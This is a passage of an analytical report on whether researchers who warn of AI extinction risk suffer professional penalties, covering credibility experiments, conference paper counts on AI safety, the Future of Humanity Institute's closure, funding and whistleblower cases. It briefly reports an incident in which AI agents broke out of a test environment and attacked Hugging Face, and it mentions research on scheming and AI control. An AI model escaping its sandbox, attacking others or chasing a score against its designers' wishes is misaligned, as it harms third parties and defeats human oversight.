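Experiments on climate scientists offer only an analogy. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, as a co-author describes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. Wilson kept his credibility when he urged action or recommended a particular policy, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. He lost credibility only when he backed new nuclear power plants. If the public judged AI researchers the same way, signing a statement about extinction would not lower their credibility, but demanding a ban on superintelligence might.

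Later work is mostly reassuring but has gaps. A review described in Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change* found no consistent evidence that advocacy helps or hurts scientists' credibility. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* reports an experiment in which scientists who joined protests against oil drilling were trusted as much as those who only endorsed the protests, but it had no comparison with a scientist who did neither. The same paper cites a survey taken around the 2017 March for Science rallies, which found that American liberals thought better of scientists after the rallies and conservatives thought worse of them.

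The nearest parallel to the label "doomer" is "conspiracy theory". PsyPost's *Psychology study explores how labeling an idea a conspiracy theory* (2022) reports that earlier studies had failed to show that the phrase makes a claim less believable. Karen Douglas and her colleagues therefore tested whether people instead apply the phrase to claims they already disbelieve. People might likewise use "doomer" for someone whose claims they already disbelieve, although the word describes a person rather than a claim and may cause harm differently.

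The participants in all of these experiments were members of the public. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear that other scientists will doubt one's objectivity, which only those scientists can judge. An experiment on the second fear in AI would send referees the same grant application with two versions of the applicant's biography, only one of which mentions signing the extinction statement.

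## Publications, posts and funding in universities

Nobody has yet run that experiment on referees, but referees judge thousands of papers on AI every year, universities open and close institutes, and funders announce what they will pay for. If academics now suffer more for taking existential risk seriously, there should be some sign of it in these decisions.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

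Computer scientists build their careers largely by publishing at a few big peer-reviewed conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) applied much the same method to 69,290 papers from ten conferences, three of them devoted to ethics and society. Both define safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and classify work on fairness and on the ordinary reliability of narrower systems separately.

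| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers, ten conferences | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | No count | No count |

The share of accepted papers on AI safety roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, as the backlash grew. It rose again in 2026, when most of the papers the conferences accepted had been written after the Paris summit. If referees had started marking down any paper that sounded like AI safety, the share should have fallen.

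The close agreement between the counts is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because both used language models from the same company, DeepSeek, and nearly the same four classes. However, Silva had a model from a different family relabel samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98 per cent of decisions to keep a paper as ethics or safety, and on 85 per cent of later decisions about whether that concern was central to the paper.

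ChatGPT probably explains much of the growth. Chatbots gave researchers something new to attack, inspect and restrain, and a researcher can do all three without thinking about extinction. Most of the newcomers worked on safety without a specialist employer or donor to shield them from their colleagues' disapproval. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a tie to a safety organisation or funder on the LessWrong compilers' list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers they could check had one, or 16 per cent. The compilers think they missed about a tenth of affiliations, which would change that figure little.

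### How the definition changes the answer

Counts of safety papers depend far more on the definition of safety than on the choice of conferences. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, 21 per cent of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. The LessWrong count, which covers three conferences, is 585 for the same six years. The Observatory covers all English-language research, but it also includes fairness and explainability. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted safety together with reliability and found 1,178 such papers among 9,439 on generative AI, or about one in eight.

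Silva comes closest to separating research on catastrophe from other safety research. She and Oduro assigned each safety paper one main topic. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72 per cent of the papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about control (keeping a system harmless even if it is trying to do harm), scheming (a system hiding its aims from its overseers), dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

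Silva counts only these 28 papers as the field's research on catastrophic risk, which seems too strict. Her data also include 113 papers on scalable oversight, or supervising systems too capable for people to check directly. Another 37 are on agent foundations, the theory of how ideal agents would behave, and three are on models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them. People who fear losing control of AI started much of this work. Including these three topics brings the total to 181.

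| What counts | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all 69,290 papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics and AI safety together | 6,408 | 9.2% |
| AI safety as Silva defines it | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| The seven topics closest to loss of control or mass casualties | 181 | 0.3% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk only | 28 | 0.04% |

The definition can even reverse the trend. Agent foundations made up 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 (about six papers) and 0.6 per cent in 2025 (about eight). The conferences nearly tripled in size over those years, so the topic's share of all papers fell by about half, while the share for safety as a whole rose thirteenfold. A critic who regards agent foundations as the real study of superintelligence could say that universities are abandoning that study.

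I don't think a change from six papers to eight shows much, particularly as researchers have been moving from theory to experiments on real models. The LessWrong compilers found that work on scheming and dangerous capabilities had grown from almost nothing. They put 101 papers in Silva's four narrow topics, compared with her 28, although they covered fewer conferences. Either most of those papers appeared in 2026 or the models used for the two counts labelled many papers differently.

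Neither count measures how many papers mention extinction. The LessWrong compilers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this badly and that even people's judgements could contradict each other. A paper's topic is also weak evidence of the researcher's motive. A researcher may study interpretability because she thinks AI could kill everyone, or scheming because her customers want software they can trust.

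Papers that mention extinction were already rare at these conferences before 2023, and much safety research appears in workshops, preprints and company reports instead. The rarity of such papers in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of a new penalty. Comparing accepted and rejected papers would give better evidence. ICLR publishes reviews of both, so someone could check whether papers that mention extinction get lower scores than similar papers that do not.

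### The argument for a broader "safety"

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers who want safe systems but approach the subject differently. They add that it misleads the public about what safety researchers do and gives people who doubt the extinction forecasts a reason to resist safety measures in general.

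To show how broad the field already was, they searched two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They then added papers by following references from 11 influential works. This produced 2,783 candidates, and they kept 383 after reading the abstracts and then the full texts. To be included, a paper had to be mainly about AI, cite the need for safe AI as a motive, and offer something useful beyond one narrow application.

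Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when part of its training data is mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including systems that tamper with their own reward signal or resist correction, and it contained the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older engineering traditions, such as those of aviation, but insist that they do not want to diminish research on existential risk.

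Their search partly determined this result. A search for "robust" returns many papers about noisy data, and their review, like the one by Bareis and colleagues, leaves out most writing on forums and in preprints. The review shows that many researchers worked on safe AI without relying on extinction as a reason, but finding out whether the narrow definition drove anyone away would require asking researchers who had left the field or avoided it.

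Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh finished their search on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so they describe the field before most of the backlash. Papers on securing and aligning advanced models have multiplied since then, which makes it unlikely that the word "safety" repels researchers on a large scale. Some of those researchers may still avoid the word, however, since the people who counted the papers were the ones who classified them as safety research.

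A broad definition of "AI safety" also helps junior researchers, a point Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not stress. If the term covers faulty classifiers as well as runaway superintelligence, a researcher can put it on her CV without telling a hiring committee what she thinks about the risk of human extinction.

### Who writes with whom

Researchers who never work together may judge each other's subjects by reputation alone. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. They used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 102,329 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and as mixed otherwise. Fewer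 than one in ten papers (609) were mixed.

They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1 per cent of the links joined people in the same camp. If authors had ignored the division, about half of the links would have done so.

Of the 4,564 authors in the network, all of whom publish repeatedly in these fields, 2,328 had a mixed record. More than half had therefore touched on both safety and ethics, so the two communities overlapped. The overall figure of 83.1 per cent matches the separate ones for safety authors (73.5 per cent) and ethics authors (68.2 per cent) exactly if the calculation ignores links to mixed authors or assigns each of them to a camp.

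Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the camps fragile. They write in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections. In their detailed results, the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, because a few prolific people connect the whole network, whatever they work on. Another of their measures is better evidence of separation. With the real labels, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent with random labels.

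Silva matched papers from the two studies and found that only 27 per cent of those Roytburg and Miller had called safety met her narrower definition. Almost two thirds were about reliability or general machine learning. Much of that gap is therefore between engineers who make systems robust and researchers who study fairness, rather than between people who fear extinction and people who study discrimination. The engineers and fairness researchers may never meet simply because they use different methods.

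Roytburg and Miller write of the "high social and professional cost" of crossing the divide, but they measured co-authorship, not what happened to researchers who crossed it. They also pooled six years of papers, so their results cannot show whether the camps moved apart after 2023.

Silva's figures suggest why some ethics researchers may resent safety researchers. In 2025 safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time, by 1,282 to 1,213, and only 11 per cent of safety papers in the whole period mentioned harm to people or social groups. But the number of ethics papers also grew, from 318 in 2020, and their share of accepted papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout.

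### Alignment gets its own track

Conference organisers can give a subject standing by inviting papers on it and recruiting referees who know it. AAAI, the academic society whose current and former leaders warned of AI's risks in 2023, ran a special track on AI alignment at its 2025 conference. It kept the track for its January 2026 conference, whose main technical track received nearly 29,000 submissions. AAAI said in its call for papers that it wanted to put alignment "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research".

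A doctoral student can therefore submit work to a major conference as alignment research without mentioning loss of control of AI. The call also covers how affected communities can help choose the values that AI systems follow, and dblp's bibliographic listing, *40th AAAI 2026*, includes accepted papers on explainable AI. The track is evidence that alignment has become a normal research topic, but not that referees welcome papers about extinction.

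### Why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The most conspicuous loss is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which did much to make existential risk an academic subject. It closed on 16 April 2024, during the backlash, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that the backlash caused the closure.

In its farewell statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In a final report quoted by the Oxford Times, Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, described "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy".

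The fullest account is Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Every former staff member he spoke to believed the faculty's measures were meant to stifle their work. Staff joked about a unit of effort, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant paid into their account. A donor offered money to expand a successful project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, but the university's procedures made it too difficult to accept.

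Other insiders blamed the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young scholars, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through him. By then the institute had outgrown the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. It had also asked its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, a request that was badly received.

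Damage to Bostrom's personal reputation, unrelated to his views on AI, may also have mattered. In January 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s, and the university investigated.

The dates are the strongest evidence against blaming the backlash for the institute's closure. The hiring freeze began three years before critics took up the word "doomer" in response to the warnings of 2023. The decision on contracts came in late 2023, and a friendlier climate might have saved the institute, but by then it had been unable to hire for three years.

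An older kind of stigma is harder to rule out. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute. Niel Bowerman, its former assistant director, said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. A faculty can hold that view without objecting to existential risk as a subject. The university would not give Ough any explanation beyond its earlier vague statement, so his account relies mostly on the institute's side.

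When the institute closed, it said its alumni would continue their research at Oxford and elsewhere, and the Centre for the Governance of AI had already become independent, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. But academia lost an unusual place where researchers could spend years on existential risk without teaching duties and with little pressure to publish in journals.

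### Hinton's Nobel Prize and Bengio's LawZero

Six months after the Oxford institute closed, three scientists who had publicly expressed concern about AI's risks won Nobel Prizes, so their views evidently did not disqualify them. Geoffrey Hinton, by then one of the world's most famous "doomers", shared the 2024 physics prize with John Hopfield, who had signed the pause letter. They won for decades-old work that made modern neural networks possible, and the prize was not an endorsement of Hinton's warnings. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement, won a share of the chemistry prize the same week.

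Hinton used his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024 to repeat his warning of an existential threat from digital beings more intelligent than people. The prize made him harder to dismiss as a crank, and some of that protection may extend to less famous colleagues who can cite him. But his prize is weak evidence of how a hiring committee would treat one of them.

In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Its main project is a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and could check whether another system's proposed action was dangerous. Bengio stepped down as scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he had founded, to lead LawZero, but remained a professor at the University of Montreal.

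Bengio raised 30 million dollars four months after governments sidelined his report in Paris, so donors at least had not lost interest. But the money was for an organisation outside the university, and few academics could raise that much.

Mila is better evidence of what universities tolerate. Its researchers led 46 of the safety papers in the LessWrong count, slightly more than Google DeepMind's 42, although the compilers credited papers to institutes more leniently than to companies. There is no comparable record for university posts in general. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) tracks organisations and their full-time staff, not professorships, and a commenter thought it had missed dozens of organisations.

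### Grants open to universities

Money for university research on AI safety has become easier to find since 2023, judging by the largest open calls:

- In 2023 the US National Science Foundation offered 20 million dollars for research on safe machine-learning systems, partly with Open Philanthropy's money.
- In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about 40 million dollars' worth of technical safety research.
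- In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners opened the Alignment Project with 15 million pounds.

These sums are small compared with what companies spend on AI, but a single grant can pay for several doctoral students. The British money is the stronger evidence about stigma because it came from a government. Open Philanthropy had long worried about existential risk, so its call shows only that it was still worried. Neither funder required applicants to believe that extinction was likely.

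The complaint that effective altruist money sustains the field looks exaggerated for conference papers. The LessWrong compilers found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 of roughly 2,300 safety papers, or about 5 per cent. They could see only part of each paper's acknowledgements, so the true share is probably higher. The other philanthropic funders on their list were credited in far fewer papers, including ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute.

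Most academics who publish on AI safety could therefore probably continue if that donor withdrew. Those who work on the narrow topics most directly about extinction may depend on the donor more, but the compilers did not break down the funding by topic. The clearest financial sign of a penalty would be a fall in public or general university funding for those topics but not for red-teaming or interpretability.

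## What happened to researchers who spoke out

The total number of safety papers and grants could grow even if a few outspoken researchers lost their careers, so the totals need to be checked against individual cases. A documented case proves that a punishment happened and may reveal who imposed it, but it is weak evidence of how common such punishments are. The risks depend on the employer. A tenured professor is hard to dismiss for an opinion, so she mostly risks losing invitations, students and influence. An employee of an AI company can lose his job and perhaps shares worth millions, though a rival may hire him within weeks.

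### Professors who gave warnings

| Academic | Warning | Hostile response | Documented consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Toronto | Left Google in 2023 and warned of extinction | Yann LeCun said he was unintentionally helping large companies | Nobel Prize in 2024 |
| Yoshua Bengio, Montreal | Signed the pause letter and the extinction statement | LeCun made the same complaint; the Paris organisers gave his safety report almost no room | Less influence at one summit; still chaired the next report; raised about $30 million for LawZero |
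| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Supported SB 1047; protested when the Paris summit downgraded safety | The summit's organisers associated such fears with science fiction | None known |
| David Krueger, Montreal | Signed the extinction statement | The pro-AI lobby portrayed him as a stooge of China | None known; has changed universities since 2023 |
| Max Tegmark, MIT | Leads the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter | The same lobby did the same to him; Nirit Weiss-Blatt called him a "panic agent" | None known |

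None of the five seems to have said publicly that a university, a journal or a funder punished him for his views. Former staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute came closest to such a claim. They believed their faculty wanted to stifle them, but the faculty had frozen the institute's hiring in 2020, before the backlash. The clearest case of a famous scientist keeping quiet, Hinton's before he left Google, involved a company rather than a university.

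Krueger's case is the most informative of the five because he was an assistant professor at Cambridge when he signed the extinction statement. He has since moved to the University of Montreal, so at least one department hired a junior signatory. But Montreal is also Bengio's university and probably one of the friendliest places for someone with Krueger's views.

The accusation about China is nastier than the label "doomer". The journalist Robert Wright wrote about it in his May 2026 essay "AI and the New McCarthyism". According to Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, the essay describes how the pro-AI lobby smeared Krueger, Tegmark and Senator Bernie Sanders. American universities and grant agencies investigate academics' undisclosed foreign ties, so the accusation could cause trouble for a professor even if colleagues would ignore an accelerationist's insult.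 There is no public sign that it has done so for Krueger or Tegmark.

Build American AI, a sister organisation of the super PAC Leading the Future, hired a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the AI industry, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. The super PAC replied that an outside vendor had used the AI "journalist" platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group, also connected Build American AI with two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posed as a violent extremist and posted a picture of an assault rifle. If the connection is real, an industry group helped to create the kind of doomer that the industry's allies warn about, and a professor who puts the existential risk from AI at 5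 per cent is also called a doomer.

Most worried academics probably met indifference more often than smears. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* observed that people had started using AI for work, school and birthday parties and had "stopped talking about the end of the world". Losing an audience this way reduces a researcher's influence, but it is not a penalty for her opinion.

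### The undeterred and the people who disclaim

In December 2025, MIT Technology Review published "The AI doomers feel undeterred," a set of interviews with people including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI. The interviews appeared in a package about correcting hype, four months after GPT-5 had disappointed people, so readers would have expected the interviewees to explain why they still believed AI posed an existential risk. This was a somewhat humbling position for Hinton, a Nobel laureate, but the magazine gave the interviewees plenty of room to explain their views.

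The interviews are poor evidence about fear among academics in general. The interviewer, Garrison Lovely, writes on Obsolete that he could not include everyone's perspective, and the people he names were already well known. The feature is about people who feel undeterred, so it was unlikely to include an assistant professor whom the hostility had deterred.

Disclaimers may be a better sign of stigma. Gillian Hadfield holds a chair in AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, and in 2023 she joined Hinton, Bengio and other experts in calling for more spending on safety. In 2026 she remarked, "I've never been a 'doomer' myself." People seldom deny belonging to a group unless membership would count against them. If a scholar with her record and position still feels she has to say this, a doctoral student might well avoid the subject.

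Hadfield may have said she was not a "doomer" simply because it was true. The word suggests someone who expects the worst, and she may never have expected it. A reader who knows her views on regulation could easily assume she did, and her statement prevents that mistake. The psychologist Gary Marcus similarly says in his author's note that he is not a "doomer" but thinks society should work much harder on AI safety. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus blames the doomers for making AI companies too powerful, so he has reasons for rejecting the label that have nothing to do with fear.

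Hadfield's remark fits both readings. The stigma reading would be stronger if disclaimers like hers had become more common since 2023, especially among people who privately think the risk is high. Someone could count such disclaimers in opinion articles and grant abstracts. Hadfield's chair is stronger evidence than her remark, because a university had to approve the word "alignment" in its title.

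### Company employees who gave warnings

Employees have more to lose at once than professors do, and more places to go afterwards.

| Employee | What he said | Response | Documented consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | Resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" | 6.1 million views on X | Anthropic hired him the same month |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours | None known |
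| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Resigned in September 2026, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives | More than 170 million views; attacks on his character | Gave up shares in Anthropic; appeared on national television |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Publicly agreed with Coxon while staying in his job | Many people called his post a blunder or a marketing trick | None known |
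| Paul Christiano, OpenAI | Warned of a permanent loss of control over superintelligence | Wide coverage | Joined OpenAI's board in the same week |

Most of the view counts for the three resignations come from Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Lichtenberg also points out that more senior people had said much the same as Coxon at least four times since 2023. His examples include a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic signed it, so a junior engineer could sign fairly safely too.

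Lichtenberg offers two explanations for Coxon's much larger audience. First, Americans had turned against data centres, which made them more willing to believe the worst of AI companies. In one poll, 64 per cent said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. Second, a cascade may have contributed, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it and then repeat it themselves. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right. Nor does it show that warnings were dangerous to give in February and safe in September. Sharma's warning mostly passed without much notice.

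### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of their test environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Coxon later told the comedian Jon Stewart that this attack, together with internal forecasts for the next models, had turned his curiosity into alarm. RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026) also reports Coxon saying that he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, though he thought the race pushed companies to skip oversight. He also said that people inside Anthropic were asking whether the model they would train in a year's time could take over the world, and that the current answer was "probably not".

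Coxon resigned on 8 September, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. His post mainly described what other AI developers believed, and he added that executives toned down their fears for the press. Colleagues, including Hubinger, confirmed his account within hours. Samuel Marks, who heads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

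Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* collected statements from nine current and former employees, including Coxon, and asked why they had taken so long to speak out. Many had done so earlier. More than a thousand employees had signed the July letter, and estimates like Hubinger's had circulated for years. One statement in the collection suggests fear. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, published his post under his own name but wondered whether it would "get me into (more) trouble". The word "more" implies that he had been in trouble before, which is believable given Zvi's report that companies discourage talk of extinction.

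The people who kept their jobs were more polite about their employers. Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he was "heartened" by his company. Coxon, who had left, called both companies irresponsible. By September 2026, employees could apparently say that AI might kill everyone without obvious punishment, but few would say that their own company was behaving recklessly. University researchers don't face the same difficulty in criticizing AI companies unless one funds their work.

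Politicians mostly took Coxon seriously. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours, and Sanders convened a private briefing for senators. President Trump eventually called the fear of AI a bigger hoax than climate change.

### The attacks on Coxon

The attacks began within a day or so, mainly from the political right. They concerned how long he had worked at Anthropic, who had paid for his education and who had helped him with publicity.

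Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reported that by most accounts Coxon had spent less than two months at Anthropic. One of its sources was a writer who had traced a photograph of him to a conference in July. RedState's equally hostile *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) puts it at roughly four months. Marcus suspects that the false accounts came from an inaccurate AI-written profile. He also thinks it absurd to call Coxon an entry-level employee, since Coxon had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for over two years.

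Townhall had better evidence about money. In 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who has financed much of the campaign for AI regulation. People from groups that work on AI risk were also among the first to repost his message. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, concludes that Coxon was a long-time doomer who entered the industry and then chose his moment to speak. Goertzel, himself an AI researcher, still accepts that Coxon's fear seems "heartfelt". A scholarship at 22 or 23 may show an early interest in the subject, but it doesn't contradict Coxon's statement that he became alarmed later. Townhall also points out that Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic. That makes a plot less likely, since he would have been helping someone accuse Anthropic of gambling with lives weeks before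 it sold shares.

The charge about publicity has the most substance. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon answered, "Not at all." Pirate Wires, a news site that covers Silicon Valley, later obtained an email from the same day in which a communications firm, DEY., tried to book an interview for him. Two people who knew of the arrangement said the firm was working with him. Coxon told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation before he posted, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to spread the message.

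His statement to the Post may be true, because the email is dated the day after the resignation. His answer to Baier is hard to defend if the two sources are right. But Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the investigation did not dispute what he had said about AI. People who expect a hundred reporters to call often hire a press officer. DEY. would also be an odd choice for a secret campaign to promote existential-risk concern, since its clients have included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, one of the fiercest critics of the existential-risk movement.

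The Washington Post wrote that people on the right had called Coxon a plant "with little evidence". Althouse (2026), in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, takes this to mean that some evidence existed, which reads too much into the word "little". More usefully, she also worried that AI risk would become a quarrel between left and right, as climate change had. If it did, American academics could face hostility from officials and university trustees who had never read their research. Cruz's reaction suggests that the parties had not yet divided that way.

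Coxon voluntarily gave up Anthropic shares that would have vested two months later, which is some evidence of sincerity. He kept his OpenAI shares, whose value would probably fall if Congress did what he wanted. In return he got interviews on CNN, Fox News and *The Daily Show*, and the Senate's attention. Because he chose to leave, his case can't show what Anthropic would have done if he had stayed.

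Marcus thinks the press should have separated the claims Coxon could support from those he couldn't. Coxon had spent three years inside two companies, so he was a good witness to what his colleagues believed. He had no special knowledge of how an AI would kill eight billion people, and Marcus says he has never seen any doomer explain this well. An academic with the same opinions would have known less about what people at the companies privately feared, but might have explained better how an AI could kill everyone.

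### The chief executive agrees

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists the three steps he proposed. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed a broad slowdown, and the Chinese government rejected the idea.

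Amodei had changed what his employees could safely say. In October, an Anthropic researcher who called for slower development was repeating company policy. Christiano's appointment sent a similar signal at OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he joined its board and safety committee on 9 September and wrote that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him calling the risk of losing control meaningful "in the very near term". A company that regarded such statements as disloyal would not have put him on its board. People who suspect a corporate plot can read the appointment as a way to look responsible.

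That same month, Hinton and Bengio signed a paper with company scientists, probably the one Exame describes in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026). More than 20 researchers wrote that paper, and their tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Company scientists were now signing a paper with Hinton, three years after he felt he had to leave a company before he could warn people. A joint paper gives less famous academics useful cover, but it also gives critics another reason to say that the professors and the companies are on the same side.

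### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

Sceptics of AI existential risk had a difficult autumn despite their influence in Washington. In the most public quarrel, the blogger Scott Alexander, annoyed by some of Steven Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, had doubted warnings of AI catastrophe since at least 2018, while Alexander puts the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three.

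In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) grants that the dangers of AI are real but says that doomerism may be counterproductive. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, he conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. The risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents, which he wants to address with careful engineering, independent oversight and legal liability.

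Pinker and Alexander disagree most about what intelligence is. Pinker thinks doomers treat it as a single quantity that can rise without limit, from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He sees it as a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. Alexander replied on 6 October that he needs only a much simpler premise, which is that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and later models will be more intelligent still. He says nobody has given a good reason why the improvement should stop just below the human level. He cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on any benchmark. He also mentions a spoof paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than people, because size has several dimensions.

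Alexander has the stronger argument about past progress, and he quotes forecasts by Pinker that turned out too low. But a common factor in test scores doesn't remove the need for experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. Not knowing where progress will stop also doesn't make extinction 20 or 30 per cent likely.

Pinker also argues that stories like the one about an AI that turns everything into paperclips confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, which requires no such wish. The Hugging Face attack gives that answer some support, since Mother Jones cites it as a prominent example of models putting a good score ahead of their designers' wishes, though pursuing a score is very different from taking over the world.

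Alexander's letter also attacked Pinker's integrity. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. He wanted to read Pinker's words to him on a stage and watch him squirm. This attack was milder than what Coxon went through, and it came from the side worried about AI risk.

Seven weeks later, Pinker (2026) replied at great length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with the ending of "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander and his co-writers had named 2027 as the most likely year, and that 2027 was then about six weeks away. He acknowledges that their median dates were later. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of extinction estimates as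 "moods with decimal points".

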